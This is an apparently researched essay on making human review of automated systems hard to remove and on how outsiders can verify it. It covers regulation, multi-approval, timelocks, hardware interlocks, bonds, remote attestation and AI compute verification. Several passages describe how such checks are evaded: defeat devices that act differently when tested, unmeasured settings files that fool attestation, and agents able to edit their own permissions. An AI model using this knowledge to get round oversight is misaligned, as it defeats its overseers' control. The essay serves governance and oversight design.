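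The FTC is now investigating AI companies. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the FTC had demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators could use the documents to compare what the companies told customers with what they did.

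Later in October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). The agency has not publicly accused either company of deception, and the reported demands don't single out settings for human approval.

### California's frontier AI law

California has gone further by turning some published promises into legal duties. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million must publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover the risk that a model used inside the company will circumvent oversight. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance, and the state's attorney general can seek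 up to $1 million per violation.

But the company writes the framework itself and can change it. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. Suppose a framework says that a person must approve certain actions by the company's internal agents. If the company removes that requirement on 1 March, the public may not find out until 31 March. If it stops the approvals but leaves the framework unchanged, it breaks the law, though outsiders may not notice.

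The law's framework is also limited to catastrophic risks, which are those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over 1 billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. The approval setting in a customer's coding agent or payment tool will therefore usually fall outside it.

### Which laws would reveal the change in time

The GDPR offers the best chance of early warning. A company must tell people about solely automated decisions when it collects their data, so the retailer should change its privacy notice before it unticks the box. It would normally also need to do a data protection impact assessment, and would have to consult the regulator if the assessment showed a high risk that it couldn't reduce. But few applicants read privacy notices, and companies rarely publish their impact assessments.

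| Law | Before harm occurs | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, if the change is a substantial modification | New self-assessment and registration | Inspections and fines |
| AI Act, if it is ordinary use | No announcement | Logs, and fines if the deployer broke its duties |
| GDPR | New privacy notice and impact assessment | Complaints, fines and compensation |
| UK data protection law | New privacy notice and, usually, an impact assessment | Human intervention on request, complaints and fines |
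| FTC Act | No announcement | Investigation and a binding order |
| California's frontier AI law | New framework, up to 30 days after the change | Civil penalties |

Everything in the middle column depends on the company disclosing the change. If it doesn't, an employee may be the first to report it. At the retailer, for example, the recruiters would notice at once that 150 hours of work a month had disappeared. EU whistleblower rules cover breaches of the AI Act and data protection law, and California protects certain staff of AI developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of its act.

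## How can removing the human be made slow, difficult or costly?

The law seldom requires a company to ask anyone before it drops human review, but the company can make the review harder to remove. It can require several people to agree, announce the change weeks ahead, build the check into hardware, let someone else hold the code, or promise to pay a large sum if it breaks its commitment to keep the review. Banks, engineers and armed forces have used such measures for decades. When these measures fail, it is often because the people they restrain found them inconvenient and left ways around them.

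### Several people have to agree

Separation of duties means that whoever wants a change can't also authorise it, as in the EU's rule for trading firms that want to send an order their own controls have blocked. A company can go further and require several approvals. Suppose the payment company gives a key to each of five directors, and a manager asks them all to raise the review limit for a bad reason. Suppose also that each director would wrongly agree 10 percent of the time, independently of the others. If one approval is enough, the manager gets it in 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, of cases. With only one director the figure would be 10 percent, so handing out more keys has weakened the promise.

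If the change needs three approvals, the chance that enough directors wrongly agree is only 0.9 percent. There are ten ways to choose three directors out of five, so exactly three wrongly agree in 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81 percent, of cases. The rest are cases in which four or five agree. The table also gives the chance that enough directors are available to approve a good change, if each can be reached 90 percent of the time.

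| Approvals needed | Bad change goes through | Enough directors available for a good change |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Two of five | 8.1% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| Four of five | 0.05% | 92% |
| Five of five | 0.001% | 59% |

These figures assume that the directors make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all report to the same chief executive. Suppose the chief executive backs 8 percent of bad requests, and all five directors approve whatever the chief executive backs. Each director also makes enough other mistakes to be wrong 10 percent of the time overall, as before. About 8 percent of bad requests would then get at least three approvals, and requiring all five wouldn't bring that down. The company would gain more by giving one key to an outside auditor and another to a customers' representative.

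Ronin, a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) built for an online game, had this problem with computers instead of directors. Withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine machines. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of them and still had permission to get a fifth signature from another organisation's machine. In March 2022, a thief who had broken into Sky Mavis took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million dollar-linked tokens, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Nobody noticed until six days later, when a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether.

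Ronin called the small number of machines the root cause and raised the threshold from five signatures to eight. Who ran the machines mattered more than how many there were, since ten more under Sky Mavis's control would have added no protection. In its later post-mortem, *Back to Building*, Ronin also promised that a person would have to be involved in future withdrawals of that size.

Ordinary companies can buy several-person approval too. Microsoft's Intune, a device management service, can hold an administrator's change until a second administrator approves it. Even the most senior administrators can't approve their own requests, according to Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval*. A company can also require a second approval for changes to the approval rules, so that one person can't rewrite them alone. If it delivers a coding agent's managed settings through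 Intune, it should be able to require a second administrator's approval before anyone lifts a ban on bypass mode.

On 11 March 2026, attackers broke into Stryker, a US medical technology company, and appear to have used the ordinary wipe command in Microsoft Intune to erase devices around the world. A week later, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to require a second approval for such commands. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks a second approval requirement would have significantly constrained the attack. The security consultancy TrustedSec finds that the feature is off in most of the organisations it assesses.

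The inconvenience may be part of the reason. Intune doesn't notify approvers about new requests, and a request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. A badly chosen approval rule can also lock administrators out of the roles they need to run the system, and Microsoft's remedy is to delete the rule.

### A waiting period in public view

A delay gives people who would lose from a change time to object or leave. Financial services on blockchains often use a "timelock", software that holds an approved change for a fixed period before carrying it out. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock Controller*, the documentation for one such program, says the delay lets users who disagree with a change exit before it takes effect. At Compound, a lending service whose token holders vote on changes, a proposal waits two days before the vote, the vote lasts three days, and a successful proposal waits another two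 days, according to OpenZeppelin.

A waiting period does little for people who don't know about it. If the payment company has to wait 30 days before raising its limit but doesn't tell its customers, the delay protects them only if somebody inside the company objects. Emailing them on the first day would give them a month to find another company. Notice is less useful to people who can't leave, such as job applicants whose applications a retailer has already received.

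Someone also has to keep the delay switched on. On 1 April 2026, thieves took over the administrative powers of the Security Council at Drift, a blockchain trading service, and stole $280 million (Fortune, 2026). Five days earlier, according to the security company QuillAudits, Drift had changed the council's rules so that two of its five members could act with no delay. Without a delay, people have little chance to respond to an alarm, although QuillAudits, which sells monitoring, argues, perhaps correctly, that monitoring would have caught the attack in time.

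### Exceptions that end by themselves

In March 2022, the Ronin thief obtained the fifth signature through a temporary exception that nobody had revoked. Sky Mavis had requested the exception in November 2021 to cope with heavy traffic and stopped needing it in December.

A temporary exemption from human review that has an end date expires without anyone having to remember to cancel it. If a company grants 20 exemptions a month without end dates and staff forget to cancel one in ten, 24 forgotten exemptions will still be in force after a year. If each exemption instead ends after seven days, only about five will be in force at any time, none of them more than a week old.

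The power to change settings can also expire. TrustedSec describes Intune administrators who hold their powers permanently, although Microsoft offers a way to grant them only when needed. Someone who steals the login of an administrator with permanent powers can use it at any time, including outside working hours.

An expiry date on an exemption stops working when renewal becomes a habit. If a manager renews the same exemption with one click every Monday, it is permanent in practice. The company could ask for a new reason each time and send the third renewal to someone more senior, but this would also annoy people whose exemptions are sensible.

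### Key switches

A person with enough access to the software could change most of these rules from another country, but someone has to walk up to the machine to turn a physical switch. Triconex controllers, which shut down industrial plants in an emergency, have a key on the front panel. Engineers turn it to "program" before changing the controller's instructions, and are supposed to turn it back afterwards.

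In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware to reach the Triconex controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers' key switch was in the "program" position, according to Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure*. Fortunately, Triton contained bugs, and the plant shut itself down safely after several controllers detected an anomaly, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022).

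The manufacturer advised removing the key and locking it away, and setting up an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in "program" (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2017). The alarm is a good idea because a key in the wrong position looks much like a key in the right one, and the plant runs normally either way. In 2022 the FBI also recommended the alarm and told companies to audit their physical keys.

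### What the Therac-25 lost

An interlock makes a dangerous action impossible until some condition holds, like the catch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, is the best-known case of a manufacturer replacing interlocks with software. Its predecessor, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks to keep it within safe conditions, as well as separate circuits to monitor the beam. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) decided not to duplicate all of this hardware in the new model, because the computer could do the monitoring. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, note that other companies were making the same choice in order to save money.

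Clinics in the United States and Canada installed 11 of the machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, patients received massive overdoses in six accidents, and some died.

The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays, which need different beam settings and different equipment in the beam's path. In Tyler, Texas, an operator changed the treatment on the screen within eight seconds of entering it, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software moved the equipment to suit the new treatment but kept the beam settings for the old one. The program does not seem to have checked that the equipment matched the beam settings.

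The Therac-20 had the same bug. A physicist who used one with students noticed that certain ways of editing the screen coincided with blown fuses, and traced this to the error that had injured patients in Tyler. On the Therac-20 the bug was only a nuisance, because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. Nobody had recognised the bug before the accidents, so when AECL left the hardware out, it couldn't have known everything the hardware was preventing. A company that drops human review after years without a serious mistake may also not know everything the review was preventing.

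AECL's 1983 safety analysis of the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine left out programming errors. It put the probability of the computer selecting the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justification. A person operated the machine during every treatment but had no independent way to see the dose. During an overdose, the beam was too strong for the machine's detectors to measure, and they showed a low reading. AECL told clinics in Yakima, Washington, and in Tyler, Texas, that an overdose was impossible.

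After the second accident in Tyler, AECL told clinics to take the cap off one editing key and tape its contacts open. In January 1987, a different bug caused another overdose. The US Food and Drug Administration then concluded that software alone couldn't make the machine safe, and insisted on a hardware interlock to confirm that the equipment was in position. AECL also added a circuit that cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. Completing all the repairs and the safety analysis took until more than two years after the Tyler accidents.

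Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers shouldn't remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. They also want companies to write down the reasons for safety decisions, so that nobody accidentally undoes one years later. In *The Therac-25*, written about 30 years after the accidents, Leveson found that software often controlled the hardware backups that companies still used.

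A circuit can measure a dose of radiation or the position of a turntable, but it can't detect whether a clerk has read an invoice. The payment company could install a key switch that keeps the tool disconnected from the bank until a clerk turns it, so that nobody could remove the clerk by editing a file. But a clerk who turns a key 400 times a day will probably pay no more attention than one who clicks a button that often.

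### Codes that someone else holds

A permissive action link is a lock inside a nuclear weapon that keeps it from arming until someone enters a code. Around 1960, American inspectors in Europe found armed US nuclear bombs on allied aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpits. At one airfield, the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. President Kennedy's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the government to buying these locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, for US as well as allied forces.

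With these locks, the people standing next to the weapon can't use it unless a higher authority sends them the code. Later models disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to get around the lock.

A lock of this kind cannot stop a crew that already has the code. Blair (2015), a former launch officer, says that until 1977 the unlock code for US Minuteman missiles was eight zeros, and that every crew knew it. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the Pentagon denied this to Congress. Blair seems to have the better evidence. According to a technical manual in effect in 1973, the code switches would normally be set to zeros, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. The Air Force's own history describes removing the code from the launch centres in 1977.

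That change came from an attempt to save money. The Air Force wanted fewer launch crews, which meant longer hours, so it decided to let one of the two officers nap on duty. Until then, a rule had required two qualified people to watch each other near the weapons or their controls. To compensate for the sleeping officer, the Air Force made the missiles require a code that would arrive only with the launch order. Companies that weaken one human check by automating a review could likewise strengthen another.

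The disadvantage of a code lock is that the weapon becomes useless if the people with the code are dead or out of contact. The US Navy's submarines went without these locks for decades, partly because submarines are difficult to communicate with.

The payment company could ask its bank to hold the code for raising the review limit. No director could then raise the limit alone, even with administrator access. This would offer little protection, though, if the bank's staff gave the code to anyone who phoned.

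### Making removal cost more than it saves

As Schelling argued, people who limit their own choices give others a reason to believe them. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees this has reason to believe the army's threat to stay and fight. A company can get part of this effect by arranging to lose more money from breaking a promise than it would gain.

A company that cares only about money will keep the human if

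gain from removal < cost of the change + chance of detection × penalty.

Suppose the payment company's clerks cost $50 an hour and do a total of 20 hours of review a day. Removing them saves $1,000 a day, or $500,000 over 500 working days (about two years). Changing the software and procedures costs $20,000, which leaves a gain of $480,000. The company's contracts set a penalty of $5 million for dropping the review without telling customers, so the company will keep its clerks only if the chance of detection over those two years is higher than 9.6 percent ($480,000 divided by $5 million). A yearly audit with a 5 percent chance of detecting the change would be just enough, because two such audits have a 9.75 percent chance of detecting it.

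| Situation | Detection must exceed |
|---|---|
| As described | 9.6% |
| The change costs $200,000 because it involves hardware | 6% |
| The penalty is $1 million | 48% |
| The penalty is $400,000 | No rate is high enough |
| Insurance pays 90 percent of the $5 million penalty | 96% |

How well a penalty deters managers depends on how likely they think detection is, and they may underestimate that chance. A manager who will have left with a bonus before anyone finds out may not care about the penalty at all. A company with $1 million in the bank can lose at most $1 million, whatever penalty its contracts set.

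Contract penalties have a legal limit as well, since courts in many countries refuse to enforce one that is out of proportion to the interest it protects. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sets three conditions on the size of such a pledge. It must be at least the client's loss divided by the chance of proving the failure, so that the client breaks even on average. It can't exceed what the client could collect from the provider, or the multiple of the loss that courts will enforce.

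If a client would lose $1 million and can prove one failure in five, the pledge must be at least $5 million. If the courts enforce no more than four times the loss, no pledge can meet the conditions unless the client can prove at least one failure in four. Better evidence therefore helps catch offenders and also makes a smaller, more enforceable penalty sufficient.

A bond avoids the problem of a company that can't pay, because the company hands over the money in advance. *Resourced Authority A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026) proposes one for companies that deploy AI agents. The company loses part of the bond if an authorised agent does verified harm, and faces unlimited outside liability if the agent operates beyond its authorised limits. The second rule suits human oversight better, because a company that loses money only after harm can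 drop the review and still get its bond back if no harm occurs.

Bonds are expensive. If the payment company borrows $5 million at 8 percent to post the bond and the deposit earns 4 percent, the bond costs $200,000 a year. That is nearly as much as the $250,000 a year the company would save by dropping the review.

Insurance can weaken or strengthen a company's reason to keep human review. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that deposits and insurance allocate losses, depending on which events they cover and what evidence a claim needs, but compensation doesn't prevent the failure. If an insurer pays the company's penalty, the company loses most of its reason to keep the promise. Charging $300,000 more for coverage without human review cuts the gain from removal to $200,000, so the chance of detection needs to exceed only 3.6 percent to make removal unprofitable. But the insurer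 must know whether the review still takes place, or the company will go on paying the lower premium.

### Repairs and emergencies

It's easy to make a software setting permanent. Intune has a setting that lets administrators without a licence take part in approvals, and Microsoft warns that a company can't turn it off once it's on. But a permanent rule also blocks changes that everyone wants. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that AI systems able to bind themselves could leave people without recourse when the stakes are high, and could make extortion easier.

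A waiting period on changes can also delay urgent repairs, as it did at Compound in 2021. On 29 September, an update introduced a bug that gave some users far too many reward tokens. The Block reported it the same evening in *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021). According to NewsBTC, the founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had controls to stop the payments and that any change had to go through the seven-day process. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* describes the waiting period as a defence against malicious code that also held up the repair. The repair took effect on 8 October, after a vote that Compound's record shows as 1,037,107 in favour and none against.

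The faulty update had gone through the same process without anyone catching the bug, and the delay then prolonged the damage. Compound could have kept the delay for other changes but let a small group stop the reward payments at once, with no power to restart them or change anything else. The payment company could use the same principle by letting any director lower the review limit immediately, but requiring three directors and 30 days to raise it.

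Stopping isn't always safe. A warship's crew may have to turn on automatic fire, and a company may have to pay wages when a flood has closed the clerks' office. For such cases, the payment company could let two directors suspend the review for four hours, after which the old limit would return automatically. The tool would record who asked and why, notify the auditor at once, and block a second suspension that week unless a third director agreed.

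If the 400 payments arrive evenly over an eight-hour day, a four-hour override lets 200 go out unchecked. An off switch would handle the same emergency, but if everyone then forgets to turn the checks back on for 90 working days, 36,000 payments go out unchecked. The off switch is better only if the emergency lasts for weeks and the directors have no time to renew the override, which is hard to imagine at a payment company, though perhaps not in an army.

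An override needs a record that its users can't erase, since they may be tempted to call an ordinary busy day an emergency. They also shouldn't be able to use the override to change its own rules. If two directors could use it to extend the four hours to four years, they could in effect switch off human review. Frequent use is a sign that the company needs more clerks, or a different rule about which payments they review.

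### Proposals for AI agents and chips

Some designers of AI agents already protect certain approvals from a general off switch. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run large computing jobs. The agent needs the user's approval to submit a job, even if the user has turned off approval for routine commands. It must also ask before writing outside the user's project folders, because it could otherwise edit its own permissions. These rules make the protected approvals harder to remove by accident, but they can still be removed on purpose, because the system's scale of autonomy includes an "autopilot" level at which the agent acts without confirmation.

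*AgenticOS* (2026) proposes moving the approval gate from the agent's program into the operating system, which would also record who confirmed an action and which version of the policy applied. This would make the gate harder for an agent or a careless user to remove, but whoever controls the operating system could still remove it.

For agents that deal with other companies' agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible or high-value transactions and a cancellation period afterwards. It concedes that people can contest a deal only at human speed. If an agent makes 1,000 linked deals in an hour, cancelling the first one the next morning may undo few of their effects.

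The most ambitious proposal is to build rules about an AI chip's use into the hardware, where a second processor beside the chip, in a tamper-proof enclosure, would enforce them. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reported in June 2025 that such devices were not yet available and still needed a lot of research.

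*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how the rules would change. The processor would accept an update only with enough signatures, such as three of five, and different kinds of update could need different numbers. The number matters most for updates to the signature rule itself. If those also needed only three signatures, three parties could agree once to let a single party approve all later updates. The designers also can't rely on owners to install new rules, since an owner who disliked a stricter rule could refuse it.

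A state that can make its own chips could still escape this arrangement by producing ones without the second processor. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts this, but expects it to happen gradually enough for other states to react.

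## Can an outsider check in advance which mode a system will run in?

An outsider can check which software and settings a machine has loaded at a given moment, if the machine contains a suitable chip and its owner cooperates. The check doesn't show what the owner will load later, so a promise about the future also requires a way to prevent, or at least delay, changes to the software. The owner of a weapon has strong reasons to refuse both the check and the restriction on changes.

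### What a weapons inspector could learn

Inspectors could enforce a ban on all armed drones by looking for bomb bays, guns and weapon mounts, but a drone that attacks autonomously can look exactly like one that waits for a human command. Altmann argues that to enforce a ban on autonomous attack, inspectors would have to examine the control software, which armed forces would find much too intrusive. Even if an army agreed, it could quickly load a version with autonomous attack afterwards, so Altmann considers it virtually impossible to confirm in advance that a drone won't attack autonomously.

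Gubrud and Altmann made the same argument eleven years earlier in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), and proposed checking records after an attack instead. AI data centres pose a similar problem. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), inspectors there would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted computations from prohibited ones.

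The argument depends on four assumptions: the two modes differ only in software; inspectors can learn about the software only by reading it, which exposes its secrets; the owner can load another version after the visit; and the inspectors leave nothing behind that would report or prevent the change.

Inspectors may be able to leave equipment behind. Gubrud and Altmann expect states to accept monitoring devices on weapons and control consoles if the devices reveal very little and their workings are public. A state that accepts a device that records attacks might also accept a chip that reports which software is loaded, though the state may fear that a chip involved in starting the weapon could also stop it.

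An army might also struggle to prepare in secret for a switch to autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann point out that an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive testing in that mode, and that large tests are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies might therefore detect a programme that no inspector could find by examining a drone.

Proving that software contains no autonomous option is harder than identifying which software is loaded. Signed software, reproducible builds and remote attestation help to identify the software, but they do not show what it does. No general method can determine what every possible program will do, although engineers can prove some properties of programs they have written with such proofs in mind.

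### Signed software and reproducible builds

A developer signs a program by computing its hash and signing the hash with a secret key. The machine checks the signature with the matching public key. With secure boot, a chip does not start system software that lacks a valid signature, which makes it harder to load another version after an inspection.

The protection depends on who holds the signing key. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains that the hardware vendor usually approves the software, but that it may be feasible to give this power to an inspector. If the payment company held the key to its own tool, it could take just minutes to sign a version with a $1,000,000 limit, and the signature would be valid.

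A signature also doesn't show what a program contains. In 2020, attackers inserted malicious code into an update while SolarWinds, a US maker of network software, was building it. The company signed the update and sent it to up to 18,000 customers.

Reproducible builds address this weakness. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the file that the machine runs. Compiling the same source twice often produces slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date. If developers remove these differences, anyone with the source can compile it and check that the result matches the distributed file bit for bit. The privacy tool Tor Browser and much of the Linux system Debian have reproducible builds.

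The source can stay private if an auditor reads it under a confidentiality agreement, compiles it and publishes only the hash of the result. That would be enough secrecy for many companies, but an army would still have to show its code to the auditor.

### How a chip reports what it has loaded

Remote attestation lets someone check a machine's software without visiting it. A typical version works like this:

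1. When the machine starts, a small program fixed in the hardware computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. That software measures the piece after it, and so on.
2. The security chip combines each measurement with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, measurement). Software can add to this value but can't choose it, so a program that loads later can't erase the trace of an earlier one.
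3. The verifier sends a challenge, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the stored value and the challenge together, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
5. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate for that chip, confirms that the challenge is the right one, and compares the stored value with an approved value.

Without a fresh challenge, the machine could send an old answer from when its software was correct. The approved value can come from a reproducible build, which connects the signed answer to source code that somebody has read.

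### The settings file

Suppose the payment company installs such a chip. An auditor has read the tool's source code and published the approved value, and any customer may send a challenge. The program reads its limit from a separate settings file. The codes below are invented and much shorter than real hashes.

| What the chip measures | Answer when the limit is $1,000 | Answer when the limit is $1,000,000 |
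|---|---|---|
| The program only | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| The program and the settings file | 52ab | e90d |

If the chip measures only the program, customers get the same approved answer before and after someone raises the limit, even though the change stops 399 of the 400 daily reviews. The attestation is working correctly, but it proves only that the tool can ask a clerk and doesn't show when it will.

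Adding the file to the measurement solves this problem only if the file contains the limit. The tool might read the limit from a database, or download it after starting, as coding agents do with policies that can arrive late. The company could write the limit into the program itself, or have the program report each new settings file to the chip before using it.

Measuring settings also creates work for the auditor. If the same file lists the suppliers exempt from review and staff add one every working day, the auditor has to approve about 250 new values a year. The company could reduce this by putting the limit in one file and the exemptions in another, and by writing a fixed rule into the program that no exemption applies above, say, 10,000 dollars. The auditor would then need to approve only the program and the file with the limit.

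*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) similarly argues that knowing an AI agent runs on verified hardware isn't enough to govern it, and that other systems also need signed evidence of what the agent may do. For the payment tool, that evidence should let a customer work out whether a payment of 1,001 dollars will wait for a clerk.

### What remains open when attestation works

The company could keep the attested tool running and send large payments from another computer. A customer who challenges the first machine learns nothing about the second. The bank could close this gap by accepting only payments that the attested machine has signed. International agreements have no equivalent of the bank, so Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared computing as a separate task from checking what a state has declared. The search for hidden data centres may depend on intelligence agencies and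 whistleblowers.

The settings may also change after the check, but automated challenges at random times would probably catch a clerk who raises the limit every night from midnight to six. The higher limit applies for a quarter of the day, so ten challenges have a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of finding it. If the clerk raised the limit for only one hour a week, the auditor would need about 500 challenges for a 95 percent chance, which software can easily send in a week. An unanswered challenge has to count against the company unless there is a good explanation, because otherwise the company could ignore challenges.

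Frequent checks still find a change only after it has happened. To give customers advance warning, the auditor could require the measured program to announce a higher limit and then wait, say, 30 days before accepting it. Customers who get a correct answer today would then know that the limit will hold for almost a month. That works only if the company can't replace the program or the machine in the meantime, so the auditor would need to hold a signing key too, and the bank would have to reject payments from anywhere else.

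Everyone also has to trust the chip maker, which certifies the chip's key. A maker that certified a false key could make any machine appear to have the right software. The payment company's customers can probably accept that risk, but China is unlikely to accept it for an American chip meant to prove American compliance. Chips also have flaws. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Updates can fix some of these, but a flaw in the silicon may mean replacing the chip.

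Secrecy is the hardest problem for weapons. Customers who can't read the payment tool's code can rely on an auditor, but armies have no auditor that both sides trust. Confidential computing may help. The owner and the inspector both give encrypted data to a program they have examined beforehand, and a chip runs it without showing either side the other's data. The inspector sees only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined for safety tests on AI models. Nobody has a comparable test to confirm that a weapon's software contains no way to attack without human oversight.

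A drone that answered a challenge would also reveal that it is switched on and within radio contact. An army might allow checks at its bases but is unlikely to allow them over a battlefield, and its technicians could load different software after a check and before take-off. An inspector who held the signing key could prevent that, but few armies would let a foreign inspector decide which software their weapons may run, especially in a war, when they might need to repair a fault overnight. Altmann's conclusion therefore still holds for weapons, though more because armies would refuse such controls than because of technical limits.

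### Gambling machines

Gambling regulators have checked software against approved versions for decades. In Nevada, a manufacturer submits a slot machine's program to the state's Gaming Control Board, which tests it and records a hash of the approved version. Inspectors can then visit a casino, compute the hash of the program in a machine and compare the two hashes. Many other regulators rely on private laboratories for the testing, and some also seal the compartment that holds the program, so that a later change leaves a trace.

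This works because regulators have powers that a weapons inspector lacks. A manufacturer that won't show its code can't sell its machines, and a casino that refuses to let gaming inspectors in can lose its licence. Those inspectors can return without warning as often as they like. A casino could still change a program between visits, but it would risk its whole business to earn a little more from a few machines.

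A gambler can't always learn a machine's payout rate from its signature, because a casino can often choose among several approved rates for the same game. Two machines with the same approved program may therefore return different shares of the money that people bet. Like the limit in the payment tool, the payout rate is a setting, and regulators need separate rules for it. Nevada, for example, requires a machine to stand idle for several minutes before a casino changes its game or odds from a central computer.

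The arrangement also depends on honest inspectors. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, who tested gambling software for the Nevada board, went to prison for rigging machines. Rotating inspectors, or having two laboratories compute the approved value independently, reduces this risk but costs more.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A signature check would not have exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. The software in its diesel cars ran the pollution controls fully when it detected the conditions of an official test. It reduced them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The US Environmental Protection Agency publicly accused the company in September 2015, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

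The cars ran the same program in the laboratory and on the road, so remote attestation would have produced the same value in both places. The program switched modes based on the car's sensor readings. Regulators had tested how the cars behaved in the laboratory but had not established what the software would do in other conditions.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. They published their results in 2014, and Volkswagen spent more than a year offering regulators other explanations.

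A dishonest payment company could do the same by writing a program that holds every large payment from the auditor's test account and lets customers' payments through. The auditor's tests would all pass, and the chip would correctly report the same program every time. An auditor who read the code carefully might notice the special case. Otherwise, the auditor would have to sample real payments and ask the clerks whether they had seen them.

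### Hardware checks for AI agreements

Researchers are now trying to apply these techniques to international agreements on AI, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Most of the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. These include counting a chip's computations, proving how a developer trained a model, and enforcing limits in the hardware. For on-chip mechanisms, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years of development and another four years before enough chips have them, or five and a half to eight years in total.

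Simpler parts may arrive sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates one to three years for secure signing on chips and one to five for chips that reveal whether someone has tampered with them. It notes that many AI chips can already sign data, but nobody knows how well they would resist a determined attacker. Ansari argues that the right aim is to reveal tampering, as it is for nuclear inspectors, because a determined state could probably defeat any protection claimed to be tamper-proof.

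Commercial use of verification has begun with checks on where chips are. Nvidia is requiring cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software, to keep advanced chips out of restricted countries, and will also send inspectors, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), one of several earlier proposals, pointed out that some mechanisms might need only software updates. Knowing a chip's location doesn't show whether a person approves the actions of an agent running on it.

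Attestation of AI models is technically closer to ready than most of these mechanisms, but customers can rarely use it. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock let customers confirm that a model's answer came from a protected part of a chip, and that Anthropic and OpenAI didn't document such a service. It estimates that providers could meet a regulatory requirement to offer one within two to three years, because the hardware is already in production.

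Cryptography may offer a way to avoid trusting the chip. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which produces a mathematical proof that a particular model generated a response. The provider first commits to a model, so it can't secretly substitute a cheaper one. The proof shows which model proposed a payment, but not whether the payment then waited for a clerk.

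Other researchers measure chips from the outside. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to look for training hidden in what the operator had declared as ordinary use of a model. Amodo, the engineering company that supplied the equipment, is building a pilot on a rack of H200s that will record network traffic and repeat some of the computations to see whether the results match. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat such mechanisms. Because the companies developing these devices want them to work, it matters that the team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes.

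More ambitious devices exist only as designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would record hashes of all data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later pick some of the hashes and demand the original data, which would be checked at a secure facility. If the operator had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records would have a 96 percent chance of detecting the misreporting.

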